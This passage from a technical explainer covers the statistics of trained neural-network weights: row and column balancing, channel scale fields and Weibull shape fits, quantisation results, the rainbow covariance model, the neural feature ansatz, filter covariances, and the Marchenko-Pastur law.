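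| Columns divided once | [[1.05, −0.38], [0.95, 1.36]] | 0.79, 1.17 | 1, 1 |
| After many rounds | [[1.26, −0.63], [0.63, 1.26]] | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The algorithm removes a factor of two between the rows and a factor of four between the columns. Ding stops iterating when the RMS values agree to about one part in a million. Sinkhorn proved that the scaling is unique for a matrix without zeros, apart from a constant factor that can move between D_r and D_c.

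The balanced core contains as many numbers as the original matrix, so the decomposition gives a simpler description only if we keep the channel scales and reduce the core to the distribution of the sizes of its entries.

The scale fields defined earlier are closely related to D_r and D_c but not identical to them. A row's entry in the scale field comes from the row's RMS in the original matrix, which depends partly on whether its large core entries fall in columns with large factors in D_c. In the example, the first row's RMS is 3.6 times the second's, but its factor in D_r is only twice as large. Ding uses the fields for most measurements because they require no iteration.

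### How wide the fields are

The width H of a scale field is the standard deviation of its entries. The entries are logarithms, so an H of 0.1 means channels typically differ in scale by about 10 percent, and an H of 0.3 means they typically differ by a factor of about 1.35.

Random weights also give a width above zero, because the RMS of a finite sample varies. For a row of n Gaussian weights, the relative error in the RMS is about 1/√(2n), or 0.03 when n is 512. In Ding's controlled training runs, the wider of a matrix's two fields had a typical H of 0.13 to 0.20, well above this level.

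Comparing two matrices that share channels gives better evidence that the fields are more than noise. Ding found a median correlation of 0.93 between the row field of the up matrix and the column field of the down matrix, which belong to the same intermediate channels. These correlations were close to zero before training, and the fields also did not match when the two matrices came from adjacent layers. Training had therefore given the same channels large or small weights in both matrices.

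Muller, Bich and colleagues (2025) arrived at nearly the same balancing algorithm in *SINQ* while looking for a better way to compress language models. In the Qwen, Phi and Llama models they tested, the size of a column's weights was a good predictor of the typical size of its input, with smaller weights for larger inputs. They reproduced the effect by training a single layer on a noisy target. In that layer, the standard deviation of a column's weights was inversely proportional to the square root of its input scale, so inputs four times as large went with weights half as large.

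Dividing each column by its standard deviation evened out the columns but increased the kurtosis within rows, which makes rounding less accurate. Balancing both the rows and the columns avoided this. The method rounds only the balanced matrix and stores the row and column scales separately in the compressed model.

| Perplexity on WikiText2, 3-bit weights | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 16.7 | 7.6 |
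| Plain rounding | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| Rotation, then rounding | 32.4 | 11.3 |
| Balancing, then rounding | 22.4 | 8.8 |

The rotation in the table also deals with unequal channels. It replaces each weight with a combination of many weights, and Lifar and colleagues rely on such combinations being closer to Gaussian. Rotation blends the channel scales together instead of recording them as balancing does. Muller and colleagues found that rotation reproduced the weights of Qwen3-1.7B's attention layers more accurately, but balancing usually reproduced the layers' outputs better, so making the histogram more Gaussian does not necessarily preserve what the layer computes.

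### A common core

Ding tested whether the differences between types of matrix disappear once the channel scales are removed, using the final checkpoints of public Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and one billion weights. For each type, Ding first divided out the scales on only the axis where the architecture gives the channels a distinct role, such as the rows of query and key matrices and the columns of attention output matrices. This brought the median k of the query, key, output and both feed-forward matrices to between 1.193 and 1.205 in all four models. Value matrices reached that range only after balancing on both axes.

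Ding's own training runs suggest why value matrices behave differently. The runs used a LLaMA-style model with 70 million weights and four versions of the training data, with three seeds for each version. The table gives medians over all the runs, and the Gaussian reference is 1.205.

| Matrix | k, original | k, rows normalised | k, columns normalised | k, balanced core | H of rows | H of columns |
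|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1.192 | 1.208 | 1.195 | 1.211 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Key | 1.188 | 1.207 | 1.192 | 1.210 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Value | 1.194 | 1.200 | 1.197 | 1.205 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Output | 1.191 | 1.195 | 1.199 | 1.206 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gate | 1.187 | 1.203 | 1.188 | 1.205 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Up | 1.191 | 1.203 | 1.192 | 1.206 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Down | 1.186 | 1.186 | 1.201 | 1.204 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

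The value matrix has two fields of similar width, so removing one leaves much of the spread in place. In the down matrix, normalising the rows does not change k, while normalising the columns brings it almost all the way back to the Gaussian value. The pattern is clear, but the changes are small because k in the original matrices was already within 2 percent of that value.

The balancing algorithm does not itself force every matrix towards the same k or impose a Gaussian shape. Ding checked this by starting some runs from Laplace or uniform weights instead of Gaussian ones. Before training, the balanced cores of the query and key matrices had a k of 1.00 in the Laplace runs and 1.37 in the uniform runs. After 30,000 training steps, the distribution of sizes in the cores was within 0.26 percent of the Gaussian profile at every quantile shown, up to the 99th percentile, whichever distribution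 the run had started from. The Laplace and uniform runs are the best evidence for a common core. The Gaussian runs are weaker evidence because they started at the Gaussian profile. Ding does not explain why training moves the other runs towards that profile.

The common core describes medians, and individual matrices vary. In the controlled runs, the balanced cores of single matrices had k values from 1.18 to 1.27. In the public Pythia models, a few attention key matrices stayed as low as 1.125 and a few query matrices rose to 1.28 after normalisation on one axis. The measurements also stop at the 99th percentile, so they do not cover the isolated, very large weights discussed earlier.

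One author did all of this work, and the controlled runs used small models trained on one collection of Wikipedia text. Muller and colleagues confirmed that channel scales matter in much larger models, but they did not fit the shape of the weight distribution after balancing.

### From the width of a field to the pooled shape

If every matrix has roughly the same core, the width of a matrix's scale field should predict how far its pooled k falls below the core's k. The argument is based on the spread of the logarithms of the weight sizes.

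If a size X follows a Weibull distribution, then (X/λ)^k follows the standard exponential distribution. Writing E for that exponential variable and taking logarithms gives

ln X = ln λ + (1/k) ln E

The variance of ln E is π²/6, so the variance of ln X is π²/(6k²). Therefore, 1/k² equals 6/π² times the variance of the log sizes.

Now write each weight as its row's RMS times an entry of the row-normalised matrix. The logarithm of the weight's size is the sum of the logarithms of these two parts. If the parts are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the first part is H². Multiplying everything by 6/π² gives

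1/k_raw² − 1/k_ident² ≈ αH², with α = 6/π² ≈ 0.608

Here k_raw is the fitted shape of the original matrix and k_ident is the shape after normalising the chosen axis. The same argument works for columns. For a k_ident of 1.20 and an H of 0.3, the calculation is

1/k_raw² ≈ 1/1.20² + 0.608 × 0.3² = 0.694 + 0.055 = 0.749

which gives a k_raw of about 1.155. Channels that typically differ by a factor of 1.35 therefore lower the pooled k by only 0.045. Because H enters as a square, doubling the width makes the fall about four times as large.

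The derivation is approximate for real matrices because their weights are closer to Gaussian than to Weibull, the fit excludes a fifth of the weights, and a row's scale may not be independent of its shape. To test how much this matters, Ding imposed artificial scale fields on normalised query and key matrices and refitted k. The fields had four different distributions but equal widths.

| Width H | Fall in k from the formula | Fall in k measured | Spread across the four distributions |
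|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0015 |
| 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.35 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.023 |

The formula works well for narrow fields and less well for wide ones, where the distribution of the channel scales also matters. The opening example has an H of 0.55, and the formula gives a k of 1.07 instead of 1.04. Rearranging the scales among the channels changed k by at most 0.0002, so the pooled shape gives almost no information about which channels are large.

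Ding estimated α from the data in the controlled runs. It averaged 0.606 for value, gate and up matrices, almost exactly the theoretical figure. For query and key matrices it was 0.791, but only 0.654 in another set of runs. The excess over the theoretical figure seems to arise because rows with different scales also have somewhat different shapes. A researcher would therefore have to estimate α again for a new kind of model, since it is not a universal constant.

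Ding then tested the relation on runs not used to estimate α, leaving out either one run or all the runs on one version of the training data. The median error in k_raw was 0.2 to 0.6 percent, depending on the type of matrix. The worst case was about 1.6 percent, in runs on text that Ding had shuffled and repeated 64 times.

These errors are small partly because k_raw and k_ident are close to begin with. Going by the medians in the table above, guessing that they are equal would typically be wrong by only 0.5 to 1.6 percent. The test also takes H and k_ident from the same matrix whose k_raw it predicts, so it cannot predict the shape of an unmeasured matrix. Better evidence for the relation is that it accounted for 97.6 percent of the squared differences between 1/k_raw² and 1/k_ident² in query and key matrices.

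To cover all seven matrix types, the relation must start from the balanced core and include a term for the rows and a term for the columns. A single fit with both terms accounted for 90 percent of the squared differences, compared with 80 percent for the row term alone. The improvement came mainly from the value, output and down matrices, as expected from the widths of their column fields.

Matrices that are far from Gaussian would provide a harder test. Ding found median values of k between 0.76 and 0.99 in the query and key matrices of two OLMo models with seven billion weights each. For row scales alone to lower k from 1.20 to 0.85, H would have to be about 1.07, so a typical row would be roughly three times larger or smaller than the middle one. Ding has not reported the row scales for these matrices, though measuring them would take a few minutes. If they varied much less than this,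 the heavy tails would have to come from the column scales or from inside the core.

### Why a Gaussian-looking core need not be random

The fitted shape of the core does not depend on the signs or positions of its entries. Two balanced matrices whose entries have the same sizes therefore get the same fitted shape, even if they compute different functions. For example, [[1, 1], [1, 1]] returns only the sum of its two inputs, while [[1, 1], [1, −1]] also returns their difference.

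Experiments on real networks also show that the arrangement of weights matters. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, used a 20-layer image network with most of its weights removed. They took the remaining weights as they stood after 500 or 2,000 training steps, shuffled them within each layer and trained the network from there. It did no better than a network restarted from its original random weights, so the shuffle had erased the benefit of the early training. Shuffling only among each neuron's incoming weights was just as harmful, even though this preserves every row's scale and histogram exactly. Shuffling only among weights of the same sign did less damage, particularly at step 2,000.

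Some of the harm came from how far the weights had moved. Across all their experiments, Frankle and colleagues found that larger changes generally led to lower accuracy, with a correlation of about −0.7. The experiment measures how well the network trains after the shuffle, not what it computes immediately after it. *Train-by-Reconnect* (2020) instead moves random weights to better positions without changing their values. In a suitable architecture, this alone made networks perform well, although the best results still required adjusting the values.

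The signs of trained weights can look random and still matter. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, replaced each weight in several trained networks with +1 or −1 according to its sign. The singular values of the resulting matrices were almost indistinguishable from those of matrices of random signs. In a transformer that they trained from scratch, most weights also ended training with the sign they had at initialisation. Those signs were random in origin, but the rest of the network had trained around them. Replacing them with new random signs would give similar singular values but change what the layers compute.

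How many weights keep their initial sign probably depends on the training run. Ding compared the final and initial weights of five Pythia models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The median for the matrices on the output side of each block was only 0.03 to 0.09, which suggests that close to half of the signs had flipped. These matrices still kept an almost Gaussian distribution of sizes, so such a distribution doesn't show that the weights stayed close to their initial values.

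*Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) tests the histogram and also computes sums of weights, and of products of pairs of weights, that stay the same when neurons change places. In small networks after 50 passes through the training data, these sums had moved well away from the values expected of independent Gaussian weights. Describing them required a more general Gaussian model, in which weights in different positions can be correlated. Each weight in such a model can still have a Gaussian distribution of its own, and a histogram of the core would not reveal the correlations.

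## Modelling the correlations between weights

A 128-by-128 matrix holds 16,384 weights, which form about 134 million pairs. One trained network gives a single observation of each pair, which is far too little to estimate each correlation separately. A usable model therefore has to assume that many pairs share the same correlation. In the rainbow model of Guth and colleagues, every row of the matrix is another observation of the same correlations.

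### From random neurons to a fixed kernel

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of d neurons, and each neuron's row of weights wᵢ is drawn independently from a distribution π. For an input x, the activation of neuron i is σ(wᵢ·x)/√d, where σ is the nonlinear activation function. Dividing by √d keeps the norm of the activation vector roughly constant as the layer gets wider.

Two networks drawn this way have different weights and different activations. They nevertheless agree on how similar any two inputs are. The dot product of the activations for inputs x and x′ is

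k̂(x, x′) = (1/d) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ·x) σ(wᵢ·x′)

A function like this, which measures the similarity of two inputs, is called a kernel. This one is an average over d independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value k(x, x′) as d grows. Its expected squared error is at most a constant divided by d, so quadrupling the number of neurons halves the typical error. The limit depends on π but not on the particular weights sampled.

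### Why the next layer has to rotate

The kernel determines the length of every activation vector and the angle between any two of them. Two sets of vectors with the same lengths and angles can differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Wide networks drawn from the same distribution therefore have the same activations up to a rotation.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for input 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
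| Activations for input 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Dot product of the two | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Response of a neuron with weights (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 2.2 and 2 |
| Response of a neuron with weights (−1, 2) | −1 and 0.4 | 1 and 2 |

The activations in run B are those of run A, rotated by 53 degrees. A next-layer neuron with weights (1, 2) therefore responds differently in the two runs. To respond in run B as it does in run A, the neuron needs its weights rotated by the same 53 degrees, to (−1, 2).

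For the general case, let φ be the activations of a reference network and φ̂ those of another run, and let Â be the alignment rotation, which brings φ̂ as close as possible to φ. If the reference distribution supplies a row w′, the neuron in the other run gets the weights Âᵀw′. Its response is then w′·(Âφ̂), which is close to w′·φ. The covariance of the weights in layer j rotates in the same way:

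Ĉⱼ = Âᵀ Cⱼ Â

Here Cⱼ is the covariance in the reference coordinates, Ĉⱼ is the covariance in this run's coordinates, and Â comes from the activations of layer j − 1.

To sample a deep rainbow network, one draws the first layer, computes its activations, and finds their rotation relative to the reference. One then draws the second layer from its own distribution with that rotation applied, and continues in the same way through the later layers. The model assumes that the layers of a trained network depend on each other only through these rotations, and that the neurons of a layer are independent once the earlier layers are fixed.

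Unlike the reordering of neurons described earlier, a rotation generally changes the network's function, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Guth and colleagues use rotations because no reordering lines up two random samples of neurons well. The error left after the best reordering shrinks as width grows, but much more slowly when the input dimension is large. With rotations, the rate does not depend on the input dimension.

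### White noise coloured by a covariance

In the simplest version of the model, every π is a Gaussian with mean zero, and the covariance then determines everything. A layer's weight matrix is

W = G Ĉ^{1/2}

where the entries of G are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and Ĉ^{1/2} is the matrix whose square is Ĉ. Noise is called white if it is equally strong in every direction and coloured if it is stronger in some, so W is white noise coloured by a learned covariance. Along an eigenvector of Ĉ with eigenvalue 9, the neurons' weights have a standard deviation of 3, and along one with eigenvalue 0.01 they have a standard deviation of 0.1. On this account, the weights of any single neuron are an accident of the draw. Training has learned only which directions the whole population favours, and by how much.

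Multiplying x by G Ĉ^{1/2} first changes x to Ĉ^{1/2}x and then applies a purely random layer, G. Suppose Ĉ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but Ĉ^{1/2} turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.8. The random layer then gives them similar outputs, because the covariance has stretched the coordinate they share. A deep rainbow network alternates between compressing the activations into a few directions with the covariance and spreading them out again with random neurons and their nonlinear step.

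Without learned covariances, depth would add very little to a fully connected rainbow network. If every covariance is the identity matrix, then under a mild condition a many-layer kernel can represent no more functions than a one-layer kernel.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Guth and colleagues prove that wide rainbow networks with the same distributions all compute nearly the same function. The theorem has four assumptions:

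- The inputs have a finite average squared length.
- The nonlinear step never magnifies a difference between two inputs by more than some fixed factor, which is true of ReLU.
- The weight distributions have bounded second and fourth moments. For Gaussian weights, it is enough that the largest eigenvalue of each covariance is finite.
- The m-th largest eigenvalue of the activation covariance in each layer falls at least as fast as m^(−α), for some α greater than 1.

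The expected squared distance between the aligned activations of layer j and their infinite-width limit is then at most c εⱼ², where c does not depend on the widths and

εⱼ = Σ d_ℓ^(−η_ℓ/2), with η_ℓ = (α_ℓ − 1) / (2(2α_ℓ − 1))

The sum runs over layers 1 to j, and d_ℓ is the width of layer ℓ. The network's output obeys a similar bound.

The guaranteed rate is slow. With α = 2, η is 1/6, so a layer has to become 64 times wider to halve its contribution to the squared error. As α approaches 1, η approaches zero and the guarantee disappears. The trained networks that Guth and colleagues measured were close to this limit, with activation eigenvalues that fell roughly as 1/m. Their activations converged anyway, and Guth and colleagues suspect that the bound is pessimistic.

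The more serious gap is that the theorem assumes rainbow networks, and nobody has proved that training produces them. Networks satisfy the assumptions at initialisation, when every covariance is the identity. Earlier theory shows that in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, the neurons remain independent for any fixed length of training. Another result suggests that they become dependent in the limit of long training, because the network then approximates its target better than independent draws could. For deep networks, the evidence has to come from measurements.

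### Estimating the covariance from trained networks

The procedure for estimating Cⱼ has four steps.

1. Choose a reference network, preferably a wide one, and run the same images through it and through the network under study.
2. Take the activations of layer j − 1 in both. Average the products φ(x)φ̂(x)ᵀ over the images to get their cross-covariance, factorise it as USVᵀ, and set Â = UVᵀ. This is the rotation with the smallest mean squared distance between Âφ̂ and φ.
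3. Compute WᵀW/d from the weights of layer j, where d is its number of neurons.
4. Rotate the result into the reference coordinates, as Â(WᵀW/d)Âᵀ, and average it over several training runs.

Averaging WᵀW/d across runs without the rotation would destroy the structure the average is meant to reveal. Suppose all the weights of one run lie along the first coordinate, so that their covariance is [[1,0],[0,0]]. In a second run, the same feature lies along the second coordinate, with covariance [[0,0],[0,1]]. The plain average is [[½,0],[0,½]], which has no preferred direction. With many randomly rotated runs, the average approaches a multiple of the identity, whatever the true covariance is.

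Fortuin and colleagues looked for correlations between the channels of a convolutional layer and found none. They warn that their method could not have found structured correlations between hidden channels, because the order of those channels is arbitrary in each training run.

Averaging aligned runs also reduces noise. A layer often has about as many inputs as neurons, so a single network gives only about one observation per dimension of the covariance. The largest eigenvalues still stand out, but the small ones are hard to distinguish from the noise of a random matrix.

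### A few directions carry the accuracy

Guth and colleagues tested the model mainly on learned scattering networks, which are image networks whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets (small wave patterns at several orientations). Training adjusts only how the channels are combined. They estimated the weight covariances for a version with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The eigenvalues of the second layer's covariance fell exponentially, then levelled off into a tail like that of a random matrix.

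They then projected the neurons' weights onto the leading eigenvectors and found that about 30 of the 128 directions were enough to preserve the network's accuracy. Estimating these directions from one network worked about as well as estimating them from many, so different training runs share the same informative subspace once their activations are aligned.

The low dimension of the covariances makes the rainbow model a more compact description of the weights. A full covariance for 128 inputs contains 8,256 independent numbers, about half as many as a square weight matrix of that size. A covariance confined to 30 directions needs about 3,400. The number of directions probably depends on the task and the layer. In larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger and more varied set of photographs, the eigenvalues decayed over about 10 directions in early layers and about 60 in late ones.

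Other measurements support parts of the model. As the three-layer scattering networks grew wider, their aligned covariances converged. Aligned activations also converged in every layer of the scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most layers of ResNet-18 did the same on ImageNet, but in the last few layers the error was still about as large as the activations at the greatest width tested. Convergence of the covariances is only a partial check of the model, because it does not show that the neurons are independent or that their distribution is Gaussian.

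The Gaussian version of the rainbow model works for fewer networks. In scattering networks with seven hidden layers, the weights along individual eigenvectors had nearly normal histograms, except in the first layer, and wide networks sampled from the model performed fairly close to the trained ones on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, Guth and colleagues found the Gaussian model inadequate at the widths used in practice. They also point out that a single Gaussian cannot reproduce the way filters in ordinary convolutional networks specialise in particular orientations and spatial frequencies. The general rainbow model allows other distributions, but fitting a non-Gaussian distribution in hundreds of dimensions is much harder than fitting a covariance.

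### Do a layer's inputs determine its covariance?

The rainbow model takes the covariance from trained weights and does not explain how it arises. The form of the gradient partly explains it. If h is the input to a layer and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Wh, then the gradient with respect to W is the average of g hᵀ over the data. Every training step therefore adds a combination of the layer's inputs to each row of W, so training can hardly strengthen a direction in which the inputs never vary.

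Guth and colleagues tested how well the principal components of a layer's inputs describe its weights in a seven-layer scattering network, averaging covariances over 50 runs. They projected the weights of layers 2, 4 and 6 onto these components, onto random directions, and onto the eigenvectors of the weight covariance, which capture the most variance possible. The principal components captured nearly as much of the weights' variance as the eigenvectors did, and the network's accuracy after projection followed the same pattern. The match was closer in the early layers than in the deeper ones.

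These principal components can be found without class labels, so much of the informative subspace seems to follow from the data alone. The evidence for this is weaker in deep layers, because the inputs to layer 6 come from five layers already trained with labels. The test also covers only the subspace, not how strongly the weights should favour each direction within it.

### The gradient account

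The inputs may vary a great deal in a direction that has nothing to do with the task. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, later published in *Science*, therefore looked at how strongly the network's output responds to each direction. They proposed that in every layer of a trained, fully connected network

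WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that input. For the first layer, this is the heuristic rule that Simon and colleagues cite. Researchers call the right-hand side the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, and the proposed relation the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess about the form of an answer.

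The evidence came from networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW, so this figure applies to the change in the weights during training, not to the full trained matrix.

They also used the relation to find out what a network relied on. A network trained to recognise lipstick in photographs of faces was 90.8 percent accurate. The diagonals of W₁ᵀW₁ and of the AGOP, which give one value per pixel, were largest around the eyes. Giving every test face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percent, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 percent. In this case a first-layer covariance correctly identified the pixels that mattered, but not what the network computed from them.

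A high correlation is less impressive than it looks, because W appears on both sides. By the chain rule, the gradient of f with respect to h is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to Wh, so the AGOP is WᵀKW, where K is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to Wh. If K were a multiple of the identity, the ansatz would hold for any W, trained or not. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, trace the correlation to an alignment between the weights and such gradients, and prove that a related alignment arises in certain high-dimensional settings.

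Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with five linear layers and found that the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and the fifth root of the AGOP was already 0.915 before training and 1.000 after. Any reported similarity therefore needs to be compared with its value at initialisation.

They also prove an exact version of the relation for linear networks, in which the right power of the AGOP depends on depth. The case of two layers takes one line. Suppose the layers start out balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Training in infinitely small steps preserves this equality. The network computes W₂W₁x, so its AGOP is

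W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and W₁ᵀW₁ is its square root. With L layers it is the L-th root. If the layers start out unbalanced, weight decay makes the relation true in the long run.

The ansatz can fail once the network is nonlinear. Tansley and colleagues consider the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons computes it exactly when W₁ is the identity, which makes W₁ᵀW₁ the identity too. The AGOP is ¼[[2,1],[1,2]], with nonzero off-diagonal entries because the output responds to both inputs when both are positive. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero leaves the function unchanged, but W₁ᵀW₁ becomes [[2,1],[1,2]] and the ansatz holds exactly. A function's gradients therefore cannot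 determine the covariance of the weights by themselves, and training has to favour one set of weights over others that compute the same function.

Weight decay is one thing that does. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from the condition that must hold when training with weight decay of strength λ has settled, namely that the total gradient is zero:

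λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (∇ℓᵢ) hᵢᵀ

where ∇ℓᵢ = Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the layer's input. This is an exact identity, and it holds for any weight matrix that the model uses only to multiply activations. It also connects the two accounts of the covariance, since each term contains both the layer's input and the sensitivity of the loss to that input.

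The two sides of the identity were generally more strongly correlated than those of the ansatz in ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained to convergence on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed training problems in which the ansatz's predictions are almost uncorrelated with the true covariance, while the identity still holds. They expect the two to agree roughly on most ordinary problems, and they show that the two closely resemble each other algebraically for one class of kernel methods.

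The identity requires weight decay and a training run that has settled. Because its right-hand side depends on the trained network, it is a consistency condition and cannot predict the covariance before training.

Both formulas are still useful for learning a covariance without a neural network. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel method, computes a matrix such as the AGOP from the result, uses that matrix to reweight the inputs, and repeats. Across 120 tabular datasets, Boix-Adsera and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.1 percent with the AGOP and 85.2 percent with their own formula, compared with 83.7 percent for a kernel without reweighting. The first two accuracies are too close to show which formula describes neural networks better.

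Later work treats the ansatz as an approximation. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the cosine similarity is typically high but below 1, and depends on the initialisation, architecture, dataset and training procedure. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026), which applies a modified recursive feature machine to mathematical tasks with corrupted data, still relies on the ansatz as an empirical correlation. The ansatz is a reasonable first guess at the shape of a trained covariance, but no general theorem establishes it for nonlinear networks.

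### Correlations inside convolutional filters

Convolutional filters from different runs need no alignment, because each pixel position, such as the top left, is the same in every channel and every run. One can therefore pool all the filters of a layer and compute the covariance between pixel positions.

Fortuin and colleagues measured the correlations between weights in 3-by-3 filters, treating each filter as a list of nine numbers. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, neighbouring weights had strong positive correlations, while distant ones were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. A 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 had spatial correlations in every layer, and these were stronger in later layers. For Bayesian networks, Fortuin and colleagues then assumed that a filter's weights follow a Gaussian distribution in which the correlation between two weights is exp(−distance),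 or about 0.37 for direct neighbours. Bayesian versions of the 20-layer network classified images better under this assumption than when the weights were assumed to be independent.

Larger filters can have more structure. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, 2022) studied filters of up to 15 by 15 pixels in two kinds of image network, ConvMixer and ConvNeXt. Each filter acts on a single channel, so spatial correlations are separate from the mixing of channels. The covariance was concentrated near the centre of the filter in early layers and spread outwards with depth. Each weight tended to vary with its neighbours, and the covariance also had a fixed negative component in the middle of the filter.

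To test whether these covariances were specific to one network, Trockman and colleagues drew the initial filters of new networks from Gaussians with the measured covariances, then trained the networks as usual. This generally beat the standard initialisation, although much of the early lead faded during training. For a 256-channel network, covariances from a 32-channel network worked better than those from another 256-channel network. Covariances from an 8-layer network also worked well when interpolated to 32 layers. Much of the spatial structure therefore does not depend on the width or depth of the network that learned it.

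They then proposed a formula for the covariance that needs no trained network. It combines a positive bump that follows each pixel, a fixed negative bump at the centre, and a mask that gives central pixels more variance. A single width parameter controls all three, whereas a full covariance for a 9-by-9 filter has 3,321 separate entries. A schedule with three settings increases the width with depth. As an initialisation, the formula usually matched or beat the measured covariances, often adding more than one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10. In some cases, networks whose filters stayed frozen at random values drawn from this covariance outperformed networks that trained their filters from the standard initialisation.

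Pooling filters in this way ignores which channels each filter connects. The rainbow model is meant to capture this part of the structure in scattering networks. The two approaches therefore describe different correlations, and a full description of a convolutional layer would have to include both.

### Thirteen numbers for a whole matrix

The correlated Gaussian model in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* has far fewer parameters than a rainbow covariance. A general Gaussian model of a 10-by-10 matrix has 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. If the model must stay the same when the rows and columns are reordered in the same way, it has only 13 parameters, two for the means and eleven for the covariances. This number is the same for all but the smallest matrices.

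The symmetry is slightly wrong for these networks, because the rows and columns of a hidden layer's weight matrix belong to different sets of neurons, and each set can be reordered on its own. Under that larger symmetry, only five parameters would remain: a mean, a variance, and three covariances, for pairs of weights in the same row, in the same column, or in neither.

The experiment used 1,000 networks trained on handwritten digits, each with three 10×10 matrices between its input and output layers. The table gives the average deviation, in standard errors, of 13 order-independent sums from their expected values at initialisation.

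| Starting distribution | Matrix 1 | Matrix 2 | Matrix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 25 | 57 | 110 |
| Uniform | 127 | 229 | 347 |

Before training, the deviations were about 1 standard error. After training, they were larger in each successive layer. These figures need careful interpretation. With 1,000 runs, a standard error is only about a thirtieth of the spread between individual networks, so a deviation of 25 standard errors is less than one standard deviation for a single network. The uniform runs also started with a narrower spread of weights, so the same change gives a larger deviation.

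The deviations reflect the size of the weights as well as correlations between them. In all six cases, the sum of squared weights moved furthest, and this sum grows whenever the weights get larger, even if they stay independent. In the third matrix of the Gaussian runs, it rose from 10 to 27. Other sums for that matrix do reveal correlations. If the weights had been independent, with their measured mean and size, the sum of all products of two weights that share their first index would have been about 31, as would the same sum for the second index. The measured values were 20 and 35. The growing departure in later layers therefore reflects both dependence between weights and an increase in their size.

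The 13-parameter model was fitted only to the sums of single weights and of pairs. It then predicted 39 sums involving three or four weights, and its predictions were nearly always well within one standard deviation across runs of the measured values. The standard deviation across runs is a more lenient test than the standard errors in the table.

A covariance that does not depend on the order of the inputs must give every input the same variance and every pair the same covariance. The only special direction it can have is the one that weights all inputs equally, so it cannot represent the 30 or so informative directions that Guth and colleagues found. Averaging without alignment has the same weakness. The 13-parameter model is a little more flexible because it treats the diagonal of the matrix separately, but this does not help it represent those directions.

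This may be one reason why the model fit larger networks less well. Its predictions got worse as the width of the central matrix increased from 10 to 640, most of all for the sums of cubed weights and of fourth powers. Those two sums depend only on the histogram of the entries. Unequal channel scales, which raise the fourth powers, may also have contributed. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian rainbow model, whose covariance gains entries as the layer widens, became more accurate with width.

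## Comparing a matrix's spectrum with that of a random matrix

A layer of 1,024 neurons with 256 inputs has a weight matrix W with 1,024 rows and 256 columns. Suppose its weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. The true weight covariance is then the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. But the eigenvalues of the measured covariance, WᵀW/1024, run from about 0.25 to 2.25. Its eigenvectors include the directions in which this sample of neurons happens to vary most and least, and with only four neurons per input, chance differences between directions are large.

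In a trained matrix of this shape, an eigenvalue of 5 therefore needs an explanation, but an eigenvalue of 2 does not. To find the cutoff, researchers use random matrix theory, which physicists first developed to study the energy levels of atomic nuclei.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the spectrum of a large random matrix in 1967. Let W have N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and let its entries be independent with mean zero and variance σ². Write Q for N/M. As the matrix grows with Q fixed, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N fill the interval between

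λ₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)²

and their density inside the interval is

ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ

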